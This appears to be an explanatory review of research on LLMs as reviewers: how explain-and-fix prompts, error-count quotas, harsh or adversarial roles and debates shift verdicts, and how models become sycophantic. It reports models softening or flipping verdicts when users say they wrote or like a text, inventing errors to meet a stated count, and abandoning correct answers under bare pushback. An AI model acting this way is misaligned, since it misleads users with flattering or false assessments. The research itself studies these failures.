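Asking a model to explain and correct each problem it finds in code can make it reject correct work, though users often ask for this in the hope of a more careful review. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models programs that were correct, each with a description of what it should do, and asked whether the program met its description. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an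 explanation and a fix.

On the programming test HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs with the first prompt, 22.0% with the second and 11.0% with the third. The other models' acceptance rates changed much less. Between the first and third prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 78.0% to 67.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 59.1% to 53.0%.

This study used only correct programs, so it could not show whether the stricter prompts also helped models catch more bugs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, added a buggy version of each program and tested five models. In the table, rejecting a buggy program counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one counts as a false alarm. d' and c come from the 164 pairs of programs in HumanEval, with the usual correction for perfect scores.

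| Model | Prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.55 | −0.65 |
| GPT-4o | Explain and fix | 100% | 73.2% | 2.13 | −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes or no | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.55 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explain and fix | 99.4% | 36.0% | 2.72 | −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no | 91.5% | 25.6% | 2.00 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Explain and fix | 94.5% | 34.1% | 1.98 | −0.58 |
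| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes or no | 82.9% | 57.3% | 0.76 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Explain and fix | 93.9% | 84.1% | 0.53 | −1.26 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Yes or no | 93.3% | 35.9% | 1.83 | −0.56 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Explain and fix | 95.1% | 48.8% | 1.66 | −0.80 |

All five models became more likely to object, but only Claude's d', which measures how well it distinguishes buggy code from correct code, rose. The rise was small and came from catching three more bugs out of 164, so it is weak evidence of better judgment. The fall in GPT-4o's d' is also uncertain, because the model initially missed only four bugs. On MBPP, a larger test, GPT-4o caught at most 19 more buggy programs when asked to explain and fix, but wrongly rejected 267 more correct ones.

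With the baseline yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 26% in the 2026 study. The stricter prompt raised the rate in both studies, but the exact rate depends on details of the setup.

Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects. On HumanEval, it raised GPT-4o's false alarm rate from 26.2% to 58.5% but lowered Mistral's from 35.9% to 31.1%, and Mistral also caught fewer bugs. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so mistakes in the explanation probably didn't cause the wrong verdicts. The wording is a more likely cause. The full prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have made "no" seem like the expected answer. It also cast the model as a senior software engineer, which may have contributed if the shorter prompts left that role out.

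Of the 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code, 48% alleged a logic error, 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the description, and few complained about style. When GPT-4o rejected buggy HumanEval programs, its explanation described the symptom correctly in 98% of cases but identified the right type of bug in only 59%. Counting correct verdicts can therefore overstate how often a model finds the real flaw.

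### Telling a model how many errors to expect

A request such as "find the five mistakes in this essay" gives the model a target number. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested six models on 123 short passages by learners of English. A human annotator had marked between three and seven grammatical errors in each. The models received each passage with five different prompts. One asked whether there were any errors, one said that there were some, and the other three gave a specific number, which was the annotator's count, two more, or two fewer.

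Replacing the low number with the high one raised the stated total by four. The two GPT models and two Claude models then reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, or 82% to 94% of that increase. The two Gemini models reported at most 0.2 more, but they reported too few errors with every prompt.

In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found only one, the word "theirselves". When the prompt said there were six errors, it listed that one again and added five false ones, four of them about spacing. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors, but only two when the prompt said there were two.

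Even telling the models the correct number of errors did little to help them find the right ones. On 83 of the passages, Yang also asked for a corrected text and compared each model's edits with those of two human annotators. Giving the correct number raised a score based only on the total by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it raised a score based on the edits themselves, which weights precision more than recall, by only 0.04.

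The stated number of errors seems to work mainly as a quota. When Yang scored the models' descriptions of errors, all six models did best with a number that was too low. This would be expected if a small quota led a model to report only the errors it was most confident about. But when Yang scored the corrected texts, the low number gave the best result for only two models.

Merely saying that a passage contained errors changed every model's average count by less than one error. The models already had standing instructions to list every grammatical error, so this sentence added little. It might matter more if the models were otherwise asked only for general comments.

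### Named checks and general demands

General instructions, such as telling a model to "find the flaws" or act as a harsh reviewer, don't define what counts as a flaw, so the model can satisfy them with any complaint. With a named check, the model compares specific things and may or may not find a problem, such as a total in the text that doesn't match the total in the table. For the paragraph about front-row pupils, a named check would be to ask what else might explain the difference in scores.

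In their 2025 study, Jin and Chen tried two prompts that break a general verdict into a series of comparisons. In the two-phase prompt, they told the model to list what the program had to do, then mark each item as satisfied or not before giving a verdict. In the other, they told it to describe the program's required and actual behavior separately, then compare the two point by point. They did not ask for a fix in either prompt.

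GPT-4o accepted 72.0% of the correct HumanEval programs with the two-phase prompt, up from 52.4% with the yes-or-no prompt. The point-by-point comparison raised this to 85.4%. The two-phase prompt raised the acceptance rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, but on MBPP it lowered GPT-4o's rate from 63.7% to 48.3%. The study included no buggy programs, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and these gains might only mean that the models had become more lenient.

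A list of errors to check for also directs the model's attention, which can be a disadvantage if the list is incomplete. In the astrophysics papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used, the medium-length prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection of mathematical errors from 2% to 41% but lowered its detection of general problems from 27% to 11%. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed in the same directions, by smaller amounts. Both longer prompts named the kinds of error that the team had planted, so they would probably help less with real mistakes that an author didn't expect.

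Detection of omissions may be especially sensitive to prompt wording, because there is no faulty sentence for the model to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the share of omissions that an LLM judge caught in written reasoning varied by 59 percentage points between prompts. Its detection rate for contradictions and invented facts stayed high with two of the prompts, one of which was generic.

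Instructions seem to help most when they lead the model to gather new evidence. With the short prompt, Claude Code read the astrophysics papers and replied without running calculations, although it could have, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts. It detected 61% of the errors overall, up from 29%, and a smaller share of its flags were false. But it never retrieved the cited papers, although it had access to them, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors.

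Jin and Chen (2026) made the check compulsory. Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, their software ran both versions on a set of tests and overturned the rejection if the original worked. For Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, this lowered the false alarm rate from 82.3% to 27.4%, while the hit rate fell only from 95.1% to 93.9%. It raised d' from 0.73 to 2.15, a far larger improvement than any of the prompts achieved. However, the tests included the benchmark's own, which are close to an answer key, and a reviewer of new code may not have such tests.

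Another option is to ask for objections only when there is reason to suspect an error. In the experiment with false premises, the researchers trained a separate classifier to estimate which questions were faulty and used the challenge prompt only for the 35% that looked most doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B then disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. It caught fewer false premises than when every question came with the challenge prompt, but it was better at distinguishing them from sound questions, with d' rising from 0.47 to 0.88.

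## What does a harsh or adversarial reviewer role change?

Users often tell a model to act as a harsh critic because they expect its ordinary reviews to be too kind. The role may only lower the model's scores or make it object more readily. Whether that helps depends partly on the model's severity, its constant tendency to score lower or higher than a reference such as human reviewers.

### How severe are models without a harsh role?

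In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave three models the same instructions and had them review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of the papers, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks. The table shows the median scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
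| Humans | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude were about as severe as the human reviewers on posters and rejected papers, and more severe on the papers chosen for talks. Gemini was more lenient than the human reviewers on all three groups. No model scored the talks reliably higher than the posters, although the human reviewers did.

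Some other models are much more lenient. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) used 50 submissions to the same conference, in the versions the reviewers had read. The human scores averaged 4.3, GPT-5's averaged 6.8, and those of two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, averaged 7.9.

GPT-5 still ranked the papers somewhat as people did, with a correlation of 0.62. Subtracting 2.5 points from each of its scores would correct its leniency without changing the prompt. Llama's scores would be no more informative if they were lowered, either by subtraction or by a harsh role that had no other effect, because it gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected ones 8.03.

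A model can also give a generous score while listing many complaints. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in the human reviews, and covered 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that the study classed as essential.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider range of average scores among six models. The study used 504 papers from the same conference, half of them accepted, and a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were 3.6 for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the open-weight models, they were 6.3 for GLM 4.7, 7.1 for Gemma 3 and 8.0 for Qwen3-VL.

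In the sample Fichtl and colleagues used, human scores for an equal mix of accepted and rejected papers would average about 4.4. The two studies used different prompts and scales, but GPT-5.5 was probably already harsher than people, so telling it to be harsher might move its scores further from human scores.

### What reviewer roles do to scores and comments

Some reviewer roles lead a model to give higher scores. In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models that have since been replaced, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, review machine-learning papers as a professor, a PhD student, an undergraduate or an industry expert. Compared with no role, Claude was 57.7% more likely to give a score of 8 as a PhD student and 53.5% more likely as a professor. GPT-4o's largest increase was 51.3%, as an industry expert, and DeepSeek's largest was 20.5%.

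These are relative increases. If Claude had given 20% of papers an 8 when it had no role, a rise of 57.7% would bring the share to about 32%. The roles also affected what the models wrote about. For example, GPT-4o put more emphasis on scalability and real-world use when it was given the role of an industry expert. But the comparison of roles covered only scores and keywords, so it can't show whether the extra high scores went to better papers.

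Asking a model for expert criticism can make its reviews more elaborate. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) had the open model Gemma3-27B review 600 papers with an ordinary prompt and an expert one. The expert prompt also included instructions to consider the importance of the problem, the fit between claims and evidence, and alternative explanations, so it changed the task instruction too.

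The study rated each criticism from 1, for a bare claim, to 5, for one that addressed a counterargument. The average was 1.58 in human reviews, 1.77 with the ordinary prompt and 2.96 with the expert prompt. The expert prompt produced about eight criticisms per paper, compared with about 13 per paper from the ordinary prompt on the full set of 11,560 papers. The content of the criticisms changed less, with the share about a paper's ideas, significance or limitations rising from 38% to 41%, still below the 45% in human reviews. Questions that pointed authors toward a specific improvement fell from 36% to 31% of all questions, compared with 44% in human reviews.

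Gemma also rated the criticisms, and its ratings weren't very reliable. When a person checked 150 criticisms for real reasoning, Gemma's ratings matched the person's only 65% of the time. None of the ratings measured whether a criticism was true, so the expert prompt may have produced criticisms that were better argued but still wrong.

Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, from the University of Idaho, tested harshness more directly in a small demonstration. Four models wrote explanations of whether each of 400 texts was positive, negative or neutral, and a judge, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Overton then added three lines telling the judge to be an extremely harsh but fair evaluator. The original prompt had already asked it to be "very critical", so the test measured the effect of additional harshness.

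Each model's average score fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, and the scores became more spread out. Overton takes the wider spread as a sign that the harsh judge made finer distinctions. But many of the original scores were close to the maximum of 5, which left them little room to differ, so almost any downward shift would have spread them out.

The harsh prompt also changed the models' ranking, mainly because the judge marked down its own model's explanations. Their coherence score fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while the other models' scores fell by about half a point or less. There was no answer key, so the lower scores could reflect a fairer assessment or an overreaction.

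### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

The main experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggests that rewording a review prompt may do little to make a model fairer. They had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident and a more cautious version of each paper without changing its content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%.

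They then tried three shorter review prompts on 126 of the papers, and used two of them to compare confident and cautious writing. Claude's preference for confident writing hardly changed. It preferred the confident version for 36% of these papers and the cautious one for 4% with the standard prompt, compared with 35% and 4% with one shorter prompt and 41% and 6% with the other.

However, the average scores did change. The standard prompt asked for a rigorous review and warned against giving vague sections the benefit of the doubt. Removing that passage, along with the list of criteria and the descriptions of each score, raised the average from 4.3 to about 4.5. The average was 4.7 with the shortest prompt. The wording had a modest effect on severity but almost none on the bias toward confident language.

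This is only limited evidence against the idea that roles matter, because all three alternatives were neutral and none told Claude to be harsh. But when explicitly told to give weight to writing style, Claude strongly preferred papers rewritten to resemble a native speaker's English, a preference it had not shown with the neutral prompts.

### When reviewers learn that severity pays

In *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash six reviewer roles, including a strict critic, an optimist, a careful expert and a "skimmer" who made little effort. Three of these reviewers reviewed each paper. Another copy of the model acted as the conference's area chair, deciding whether to accept the paper and ranking the reviews. Each reviewer's rating rose or fell with its review's rank, under a simplified version of the Elo system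 used in chess.

The expert role earned the highest ratings, and the skimmer did very badly. The study doesn't report separate accuracy figures for the critic or the optimist, but it compares three setups to show what happened when reviewers could adapt. Nobody saw the ratings in the first setup, the area chair saw them in the second, and in the third the reviewers also saw their own and could respond to them.

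The published results are consistent with a sample of 60 papers, of which the real conference rejected 38 and accepted 22. In the table, those decisions count as the correct answers, and a rejection counts as an objection.

| Who saw the ratings | Rejected papers also rejected by the model | Accepted papers rejected by the model | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 of 38 | 5 of 22 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
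| Area chair | 21 of 38 | 3 of 22 | 67% | 1.23 | 0.48 |
| Area chair and reviewers | 28 of 38 | 8 of 22 | 70% | 0.98 | −0.14 |

Showing the ratings to the area chair seems to have improved its judgment, perhaps because it could discount the careless reviewers. When the reviewers also saw their ratings, the decisions mostly became harsher. Accuracy still rose slightly because most of the papers deserved rejection, but d' did not rise. The numbers are too small to show that judgment got worse.

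Huang and colleagues found that ratings for the critic and an overconfident "bluffer" partly recovered in this third setup. The two roles had mainly changed the tone, confidence and choice of points, without consistently improving the substance. A model that rewards reviews for sounding rigorous can therefore encourage harsher reviews without improving the criticism.

### A shift toward suspicion without a change of role

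In Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment, detailed accounts of checking made models more suspicious without lowering their sensitivity. Every prompt described the model as an independent quality-control reviewer and warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong, so a role did not cause that shift.

Each of the three steps from no account to the most detailed one multiplied the odds of a false alarm by about 1.44. Many of the false alarms occurred because the models couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review was about. Naming the restaurant eliminated that problem, but more detailed accounts still led to more false alarms in the three open-weight models. In Qwen3-next-80b, for example, the false alarm rate rose from 25% to 65%. The models often treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it.

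A harsh role might work in the same way, by making a model require more evidence before it approves something. The experimenters estimated that the extra strictness would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Asking the model how confident it is may not help, because Qwen's average confidence score was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

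### Adversarial reviewers that help revise a draft

Harsh criticism might be more useful when another model can decide what to do with it. In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) had DeepSeek v4 Pro write technical documents and two other models criticize them. One reviewer, the "devil's advocate", challenged design choices, and the other, the "proposal destroyer", looked for crashes, data loss and security gaps. DeepSeek could reject their suggestions, and a model then settled each dispute. After two rounds of review and revision, DeepSeek scored the final documents against drafts it had written without review.

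| Task | Change in score after adversarial review |
|---|---|
| Security audit | +27.6% |
| Code generation | +20.8% |
| Architecture design | +15.6% |
| Proposal review | −0.8% |
| Requirements analysis | −7.5% |

The average score rose from 23.8 to 26.2 out of 50, a gain of 10.1%. When one of the reviewers, MiMo-v2.5-pro, scored the same documents, the gain was only 2.7% and not statistically significant. Neither scorer was independent, because one had written the documents and the other had helped revise them.

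The loss on requirements analysis may have occurred because the task called for a complete list of what a system needed, but the devil's advocate suggested removing necessary parts. The score for completeness fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. When Zhou and colleagues told that reviewer to look for missing requirements instead, the loss was smaller but didn't disappear. The reviewers also saw only the first 3,000 characters of each document, which would make it hard to judge whether a long one was complete.

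The gains are harder to attribute to the adversarial roles because the comparison drafts had no review or revision, and the experiment did not include two neutral reviewers with the same opportunity to suggest changes. The reviewers' instructions also told them what to look for, and even a neutrally worded instruction to check for security gaps would probably improve a security audit. Of 212 disputes over the reviewers' suggestions, 58% ended in favor of the original document, 27% in a compromise and 15% in favor of the reviewer. However, DeepSeek judged the disputes over MiMo's suggestions after it had already rejected those suggestions once.

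### Opponents in debates between models

In a debate, an opponent role is meant to stop models from agreeing too quickly. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, which newer models have since replaced. The models answered multiple-choice questions, read each other's answers and could then change their own over several rounds.

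Two models debating without assigned roles or a judge often failed to agree on the right answer even when one of them started with it. The failure rate in such cases was 55% to 86%, depending on the models and the questions. Some pairs agreed on a wrong answer, and others remained divided. On a test of common sense, debates of this kind reached 81.0% to 83.7% accuracy, while the better model in each pair reached 85.0% or 85.5% alone.

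The experimenters then gave each debater one of eight roles, from a "troublemaker" who reasoned independently and was willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who valued harmony above accuracy. Highly agreeable debaters generally did worst. Pairing a troublemaker with a more cooperative partner often worked best, perhaps because at least one debater has to be willing to accept a good argument. But when Qwen debated Llama on common-sense questions, two troublemakers did best.

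The benefits of these roles were small. In that debate between Qwen and Llama, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% across 81 combinations of settings, below the 85.5% that Qwen reached alone. Picking the best of so many combinations after seeing the results makes the roles look more effective than they are.

Adding a third model or a judge made a larger difference. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, two copies of Qwen and one of Llama reached 73.0% without assigned roles, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone. The baseline was a single answer, though, so some of the gain may come from having three models vote. Two copies of Qwen improved from 66.6% to 71.1% when a judge chose between their final answers. Making the judge more or less agreeable hardly mattered.

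Disagreement can therefore help when at least one model has the right answer and the group has a good way to recognize it, but not when the models argue and then give in just to agree. Yao and colleagues found that the debaters who most often abandoned correct answers also tended to echo the others without giving their own reasons, according to an LLM judge.

Models don't always sustain an assigned character either. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) describes 40 sessions in which a single model played several people drafting a constitution for AI agents. It lists sycophancy and persona collapse, where a model stops playing its character, among the failures of such a setup. Even so, an adversary called the Hegemon, included in some sessions, cast nearly all the votes against the most widely accepted proposals. A model can evidently keep voting no when its role requires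 it, but these votes are little evidence of the quality of its objections.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows that a harsh role makes a model better at telling flawed work from sound work. The best-supported effect is that it lowers scores, and the evidence for this comes mainly from a demonstration with one judge. Adversarial review may improve some documents, but nobody has separated the effect of the hostile role from the effects of specific instructions and extra revision.

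A direct test would use papers with planted errors and clean copies of the same papers. A current model would review each copy several times in a neutral role, a harsh role, and a neutral role with a list of specific checks. If the harsh role changed only the model's tone and its threshold for flagging a paper, the model would flag more of both the flawed and the clean papers, with little change in d', which measures how well it distinguishes them.

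The model should also state how likely each paper is to contain a serious error, from 0 to 100. Researchers could then count how often a flawed paper received a higher number than a clean one. A role that raised every number by the same amount would not change this count, but better judgment would increase it. Another model could rewrite all the objections in the same neutral style before grading, so that a severe tone doesn't influence the graders.

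Zubeldia and colleagues have suitable material, with planted errors and clean copies, but only 30 papers. An experiment would need roughly 700 flawed and 700 clean papers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3 increase in d' from the harsh role, assuming hit and false alarm rates similar to those in the hypothetical example of neutral and harsh prompts. It could use fewer if the model gave similar verdicts on the same paper in both roles.

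## Is a model kinder to a text when the user wrote it?

Besides assigning a model the role of reviewer, a prompt can reveal who wrote the text or what the user hopes to hear. Either can lead to feedback sycophancy.

A change in the model's assessment matters more than a kinder tone. If a model praises a draft but still explains its main flaw, the writer gets the same information more gently, but if it omits the flaw, the writer may act on bad advice. An experiment that measures only how positive a comment sounds can't distinguish these cases.

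### The original feedback experiment

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since replaced by newer models. The models commented on solutions to mathematics problems, arguments and poems. GPT-3.5 wrote the 300 arguments, each built around a particular logical error, and four of the models wrote the 400 poems.

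Each model first commented on a text without any information about the user. It then commented again with one sentence added to the prompt, in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 compared each new comment with the original and chose the more positive one. Feedback positivity is the share of texts for which GPT-4 chose the new comment. An added sentence that made no difference should score about 50%, because the models' comments varied at random between runs.

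The comments became more positive when users said that they liked or had written the text, and more negative when they said that they disliked it. To express the effect as one number, the team averaged this difference over the three kinds of text:

Feedback sycophancy = positivity when the user seems to favor the text − positivity when the user seems not to

The measure captures the direction of a change but not its size. If a model began every reply to an author with "Nice work!" and otherwise repeated its original comment, its positivity could approach 100%. GPT-4 also didn't check whether the comments were correct, so the scores can't show how often a model hid a flaw.

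In at least one published example, the verdict changed as well. Claude 2 read a correct explanation of why the sun looks white from space. The model called the argument strong and its premise accurate when the user liked it, but when the user disliked it, the model said the premise was flawed and wrongly denied that sunlight contains a mix of all visible colors. Because a user's dislike can produce false criticism, a user can't get an honest review just by pretending to hate the text.

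Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in the data that developers use for training. They analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. No feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, though, and people also preferred truthful replies. This supports the idea that training on human judgments encourages sycophancy, but doesn't show how much of the bias in feedback comes from that training.

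### Judging a stranger and judging the user

A later experiment compared verdicts instead of tone, but the verdicts were on people's conduct and opinions, not the quality of their writing. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

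In the third-party version, the team asked the model to comment on or evaluate "the narrator's actions", using five wordings and taking the majority verdict. In the user version, they sent the post alone, as if the user were describing their own behavior. GPT-4.1 then labeled whether each reply implied that the person had acted wrongly. On a sample of 70 replies, its labels agreed well with the majority view of three human annotators.

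In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury toward a conviction. A model asked to evaluate the narrator called these actions highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the same post came from the user, the model was much milder, saying that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial and that jurors should be impartial and decide only on the evidence.

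All seven models were more lenient in the user version. Claude dropped the smallest share of its critical verdicts (27.7%) and Llama the largest (46.3%). The percentages below come from the study, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Model | Posts judged critically as a third party's | Critical verdicts that disappeared for the user | Favorable verdicts that became critical |
|---|---|---|---|
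| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 of 200 | 52 (27.7%) | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5 | 143 of 200 | 58 (40.6%) | 2 of 57 (3.5%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 175 of 200 | 81 (46.3%) | 1 of 25 (4.0%) |

However, the two versions differed in more than whose story it was. Only the third-party prompt asked for an evaluation, and the verdict for that version came from five answers instead of one.

Using five answers instead of one probably matters little. On average, Llama's answers matched its own majority verdict 93.8% of the time and Claude's matched 96.8%, so a single answer would rarely differ from the majority. Random variation would also have turned some favorable verdicts into critical ones, but that almost never happened.

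The missing request for an evaluation is a more serious problem. People who post on this forum usually want a verdict, but a model given only the story may reasonably respond with sympathy. The labels had only two values, so a sympathetic reply with no judgment counted as a favorable verdict. A request can also have a large effect by itself, as it did when researchers asked models to check the premises of faulty math problems.

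The figures of 27.7% to 46.3% therefore combine the effect of judging the user with the effect of not being asked for a judgment. A better comparison would ask the model to evaluate "the narrator's actions" in one version and "my actions" in the other, with everything else the same. The study also had no answer key. Claude judged 94% of the narrators to be in the wrong, and some of those verdicts may have been too harsh. In those cases, the milder reply to the user was the better one.

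A repeat of the comparison used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, with labels that also allowed for partial agreement and for taking no position. Of the opinions Llama disagreed with when they were attributed to a third party, it partly agreed with 46.8% when they were attributed to the user. GPT-5 more often avoided taking a position, as it did on 23.5% of the opinions it had partly agreed with when they were attributed to a third party. Complete reversals from disagreement to agreement were rare or absent in every model.

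### How the user's mood affects the verdict

Li and colleagues also tested whether models are more lenient when they are told how a user feels. They added a description of the user's recent mood to the system prompt, such as that the user had been feeling sad lately, and compared the replies with those to the same post alone. Neither version asked for an evaluation, so such a request can't explain any difference in the replies.

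Every model lost more of its critical verdicts when it had information about the user's mood. Loneliness had the largest average effect, adding 12.9 percentage points to the loss, and distress added 10.3. Gemini's loss increased the most, by 17 to 25 points, while Claude's and Llama's changed least.

Joy also had an effect, adding 7.8 points on average. More than half of the effect of loneliness may therefore come from mentioning any feeling, or even any personal detail, rather than from a reluctance to criticize an unhappy user. Testing a neutral sentence, such as one saying that the user had recently moved house, would help separate these explanations.

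For some models, it also mattered where the user's mood was mentioned. When the user mentioned feeling distressed in an earlier message, Claude's rate of critical verdicts fell by an extra 16 points, a much larger drop than when the system prompt contained the same information.

With the unpopular opinions, negative moods mostly made the models evasive. GPT-4o disagreed with about 38 of the posts when they came from a third party. When it was told that the user was angry, the share of these posts on which it took no position rose by 63 percentage points, or about 24 posts. Negative moods also generally made models less likely to move from partial to full agreement. Gemini often restated the opinion and added that the issue was complex, while DeepSeek often discussed the user's feelings instead.

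The study measured tone separately from the verdict. Replies contained more empathy in all 49 combinations of model and mood, and significantly more hedging words, such as "perhaps", in 35 of them. Empathy was highest in replies that took no position, but it was also fairly high in replies that disagreed with the user.

### Questions, statements and speakers

Several other experiments that are often relevant to discussions of feedback tested claims and opinions instead of a user's writing. In *Ask don't tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no clear answer, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They rewrote each question as ten statements. Some asserted the claim or its opposite, and others presented it as something that "I" or "the user" believed or was convinced of.

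GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to questions and statements, and two LLM judges scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, and "I believe" led to higher scores than "the user believes", by a smaller margin. These scores don't measure whether first-person wording also changes a model's internal processing.

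Part of the gap between questions and statements probably comes from the scoring. The judges looked for excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, but a plain question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The topics also had no correct answers, so a lower score can't show that a reply was more accurate. The two judges disagreed about how sycophantic the replies were, and the gap between them (1.44 on the scale of the statistical analysis) was almost as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 (1.56).

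In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) asked five small models about 790 common misconceptions and facts. In one prompt, they presented a claim and asked whether it was correct. In the other, they presented the claim as a reply in a conversation between two speakers, neither of them the user, and asked whether the speaker who made it was correct.

The published accuracies are enough to calculate d' and c, counting rejecting a false claim as a hit and rejecting a true one as a false alarm. In each cell, the first figure is for a statement and the second is for a speaker.

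| Model | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3% / 67.3% | 39.8% / 24.9% | 1.11 / 1.13 | −0.30 / 0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 90.4% / 78.5% | 43.4% / 24.6% | 1.47 / 1.48 | −0.57 / −0.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.9% / 64.4% | 26.4% / 15.6% | 1.33 / 1.38 | −0.04 / 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.7% / 77.8% | 65.0% / 63.0% | 0.45 / 0.43 | −0.61 / −0.55 |
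| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% / 85.5% | 68.7% / 74.3% | 0.49 / 0.41 | −0.73 / −0.86 |

Mentioning a speaker made the first three models less willing to object (c rose substantially), but they distinguished true claims from false ones about as well as before (d' was almost unchanged). Llama 3.1 8B shifted slightly in the other direction, rejecting more claims, both true and false.

A larger follow-up found that the direction also depends on the subject. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, tested four models on 3,244 items from nine benchmarks and a collection of disputes from Reddit. They measured the shift with a deference score:

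Deference score = change in accuracy on correct speakers − change in accuracy on incorrect speakers

Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose by 15.8 points when the speaker was right and fell by 18.0 points when the speaker was wrong. Its average accuracy barely changed, but its deference score was 33.8. GPT-4o's score ranged from −53 on graduate-level science, where it judged speakers correct much less often than statements, to 58 on the Reddit disputes.

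Labeling the speaker "LLM" instead of "User" lowered the score by 17.7 points with GPT-4o mini, whereas changing the speaker's gender or apparent ethnicity had little effect. The model still deferred somewhat to the AI speaker. This suggests that models may be more reluctant to contradict people than AIs, even people outside the conversation. But the test used one small model and one set of questions, and a model might also have reason to trust AI-written claims less. Information about an author doesn't always change an assessment either, since author prestige had no measurable effect in Alharbi's audit of conference papers.

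### What happens when the user disagrees

A user who dislikes a review can reply that it is wrong. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied this kind of pressure with eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They tested answers to multiple-choice factual questions rather than reviews of a text. After a model answered, the user challenged it with a different answer taken from another model.

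When the challenge included the other model's full reasoning, the models switched answers 56.1% of the time. When they saw both answers side by side, they picked the other answer 43.6% of the time. All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini switched more often in conversation.

The most effective challenge was a short assertion such as "The answer should be C", which succeeded 84.5% of the time. A more formal request to assess the same answer, also without reasons, succeeded 24.1% of the time. Tone may not be the only cause of this difference, because the formal request also told the model to consider its own earlier analysis, and the short assertion could sound like an instruction.

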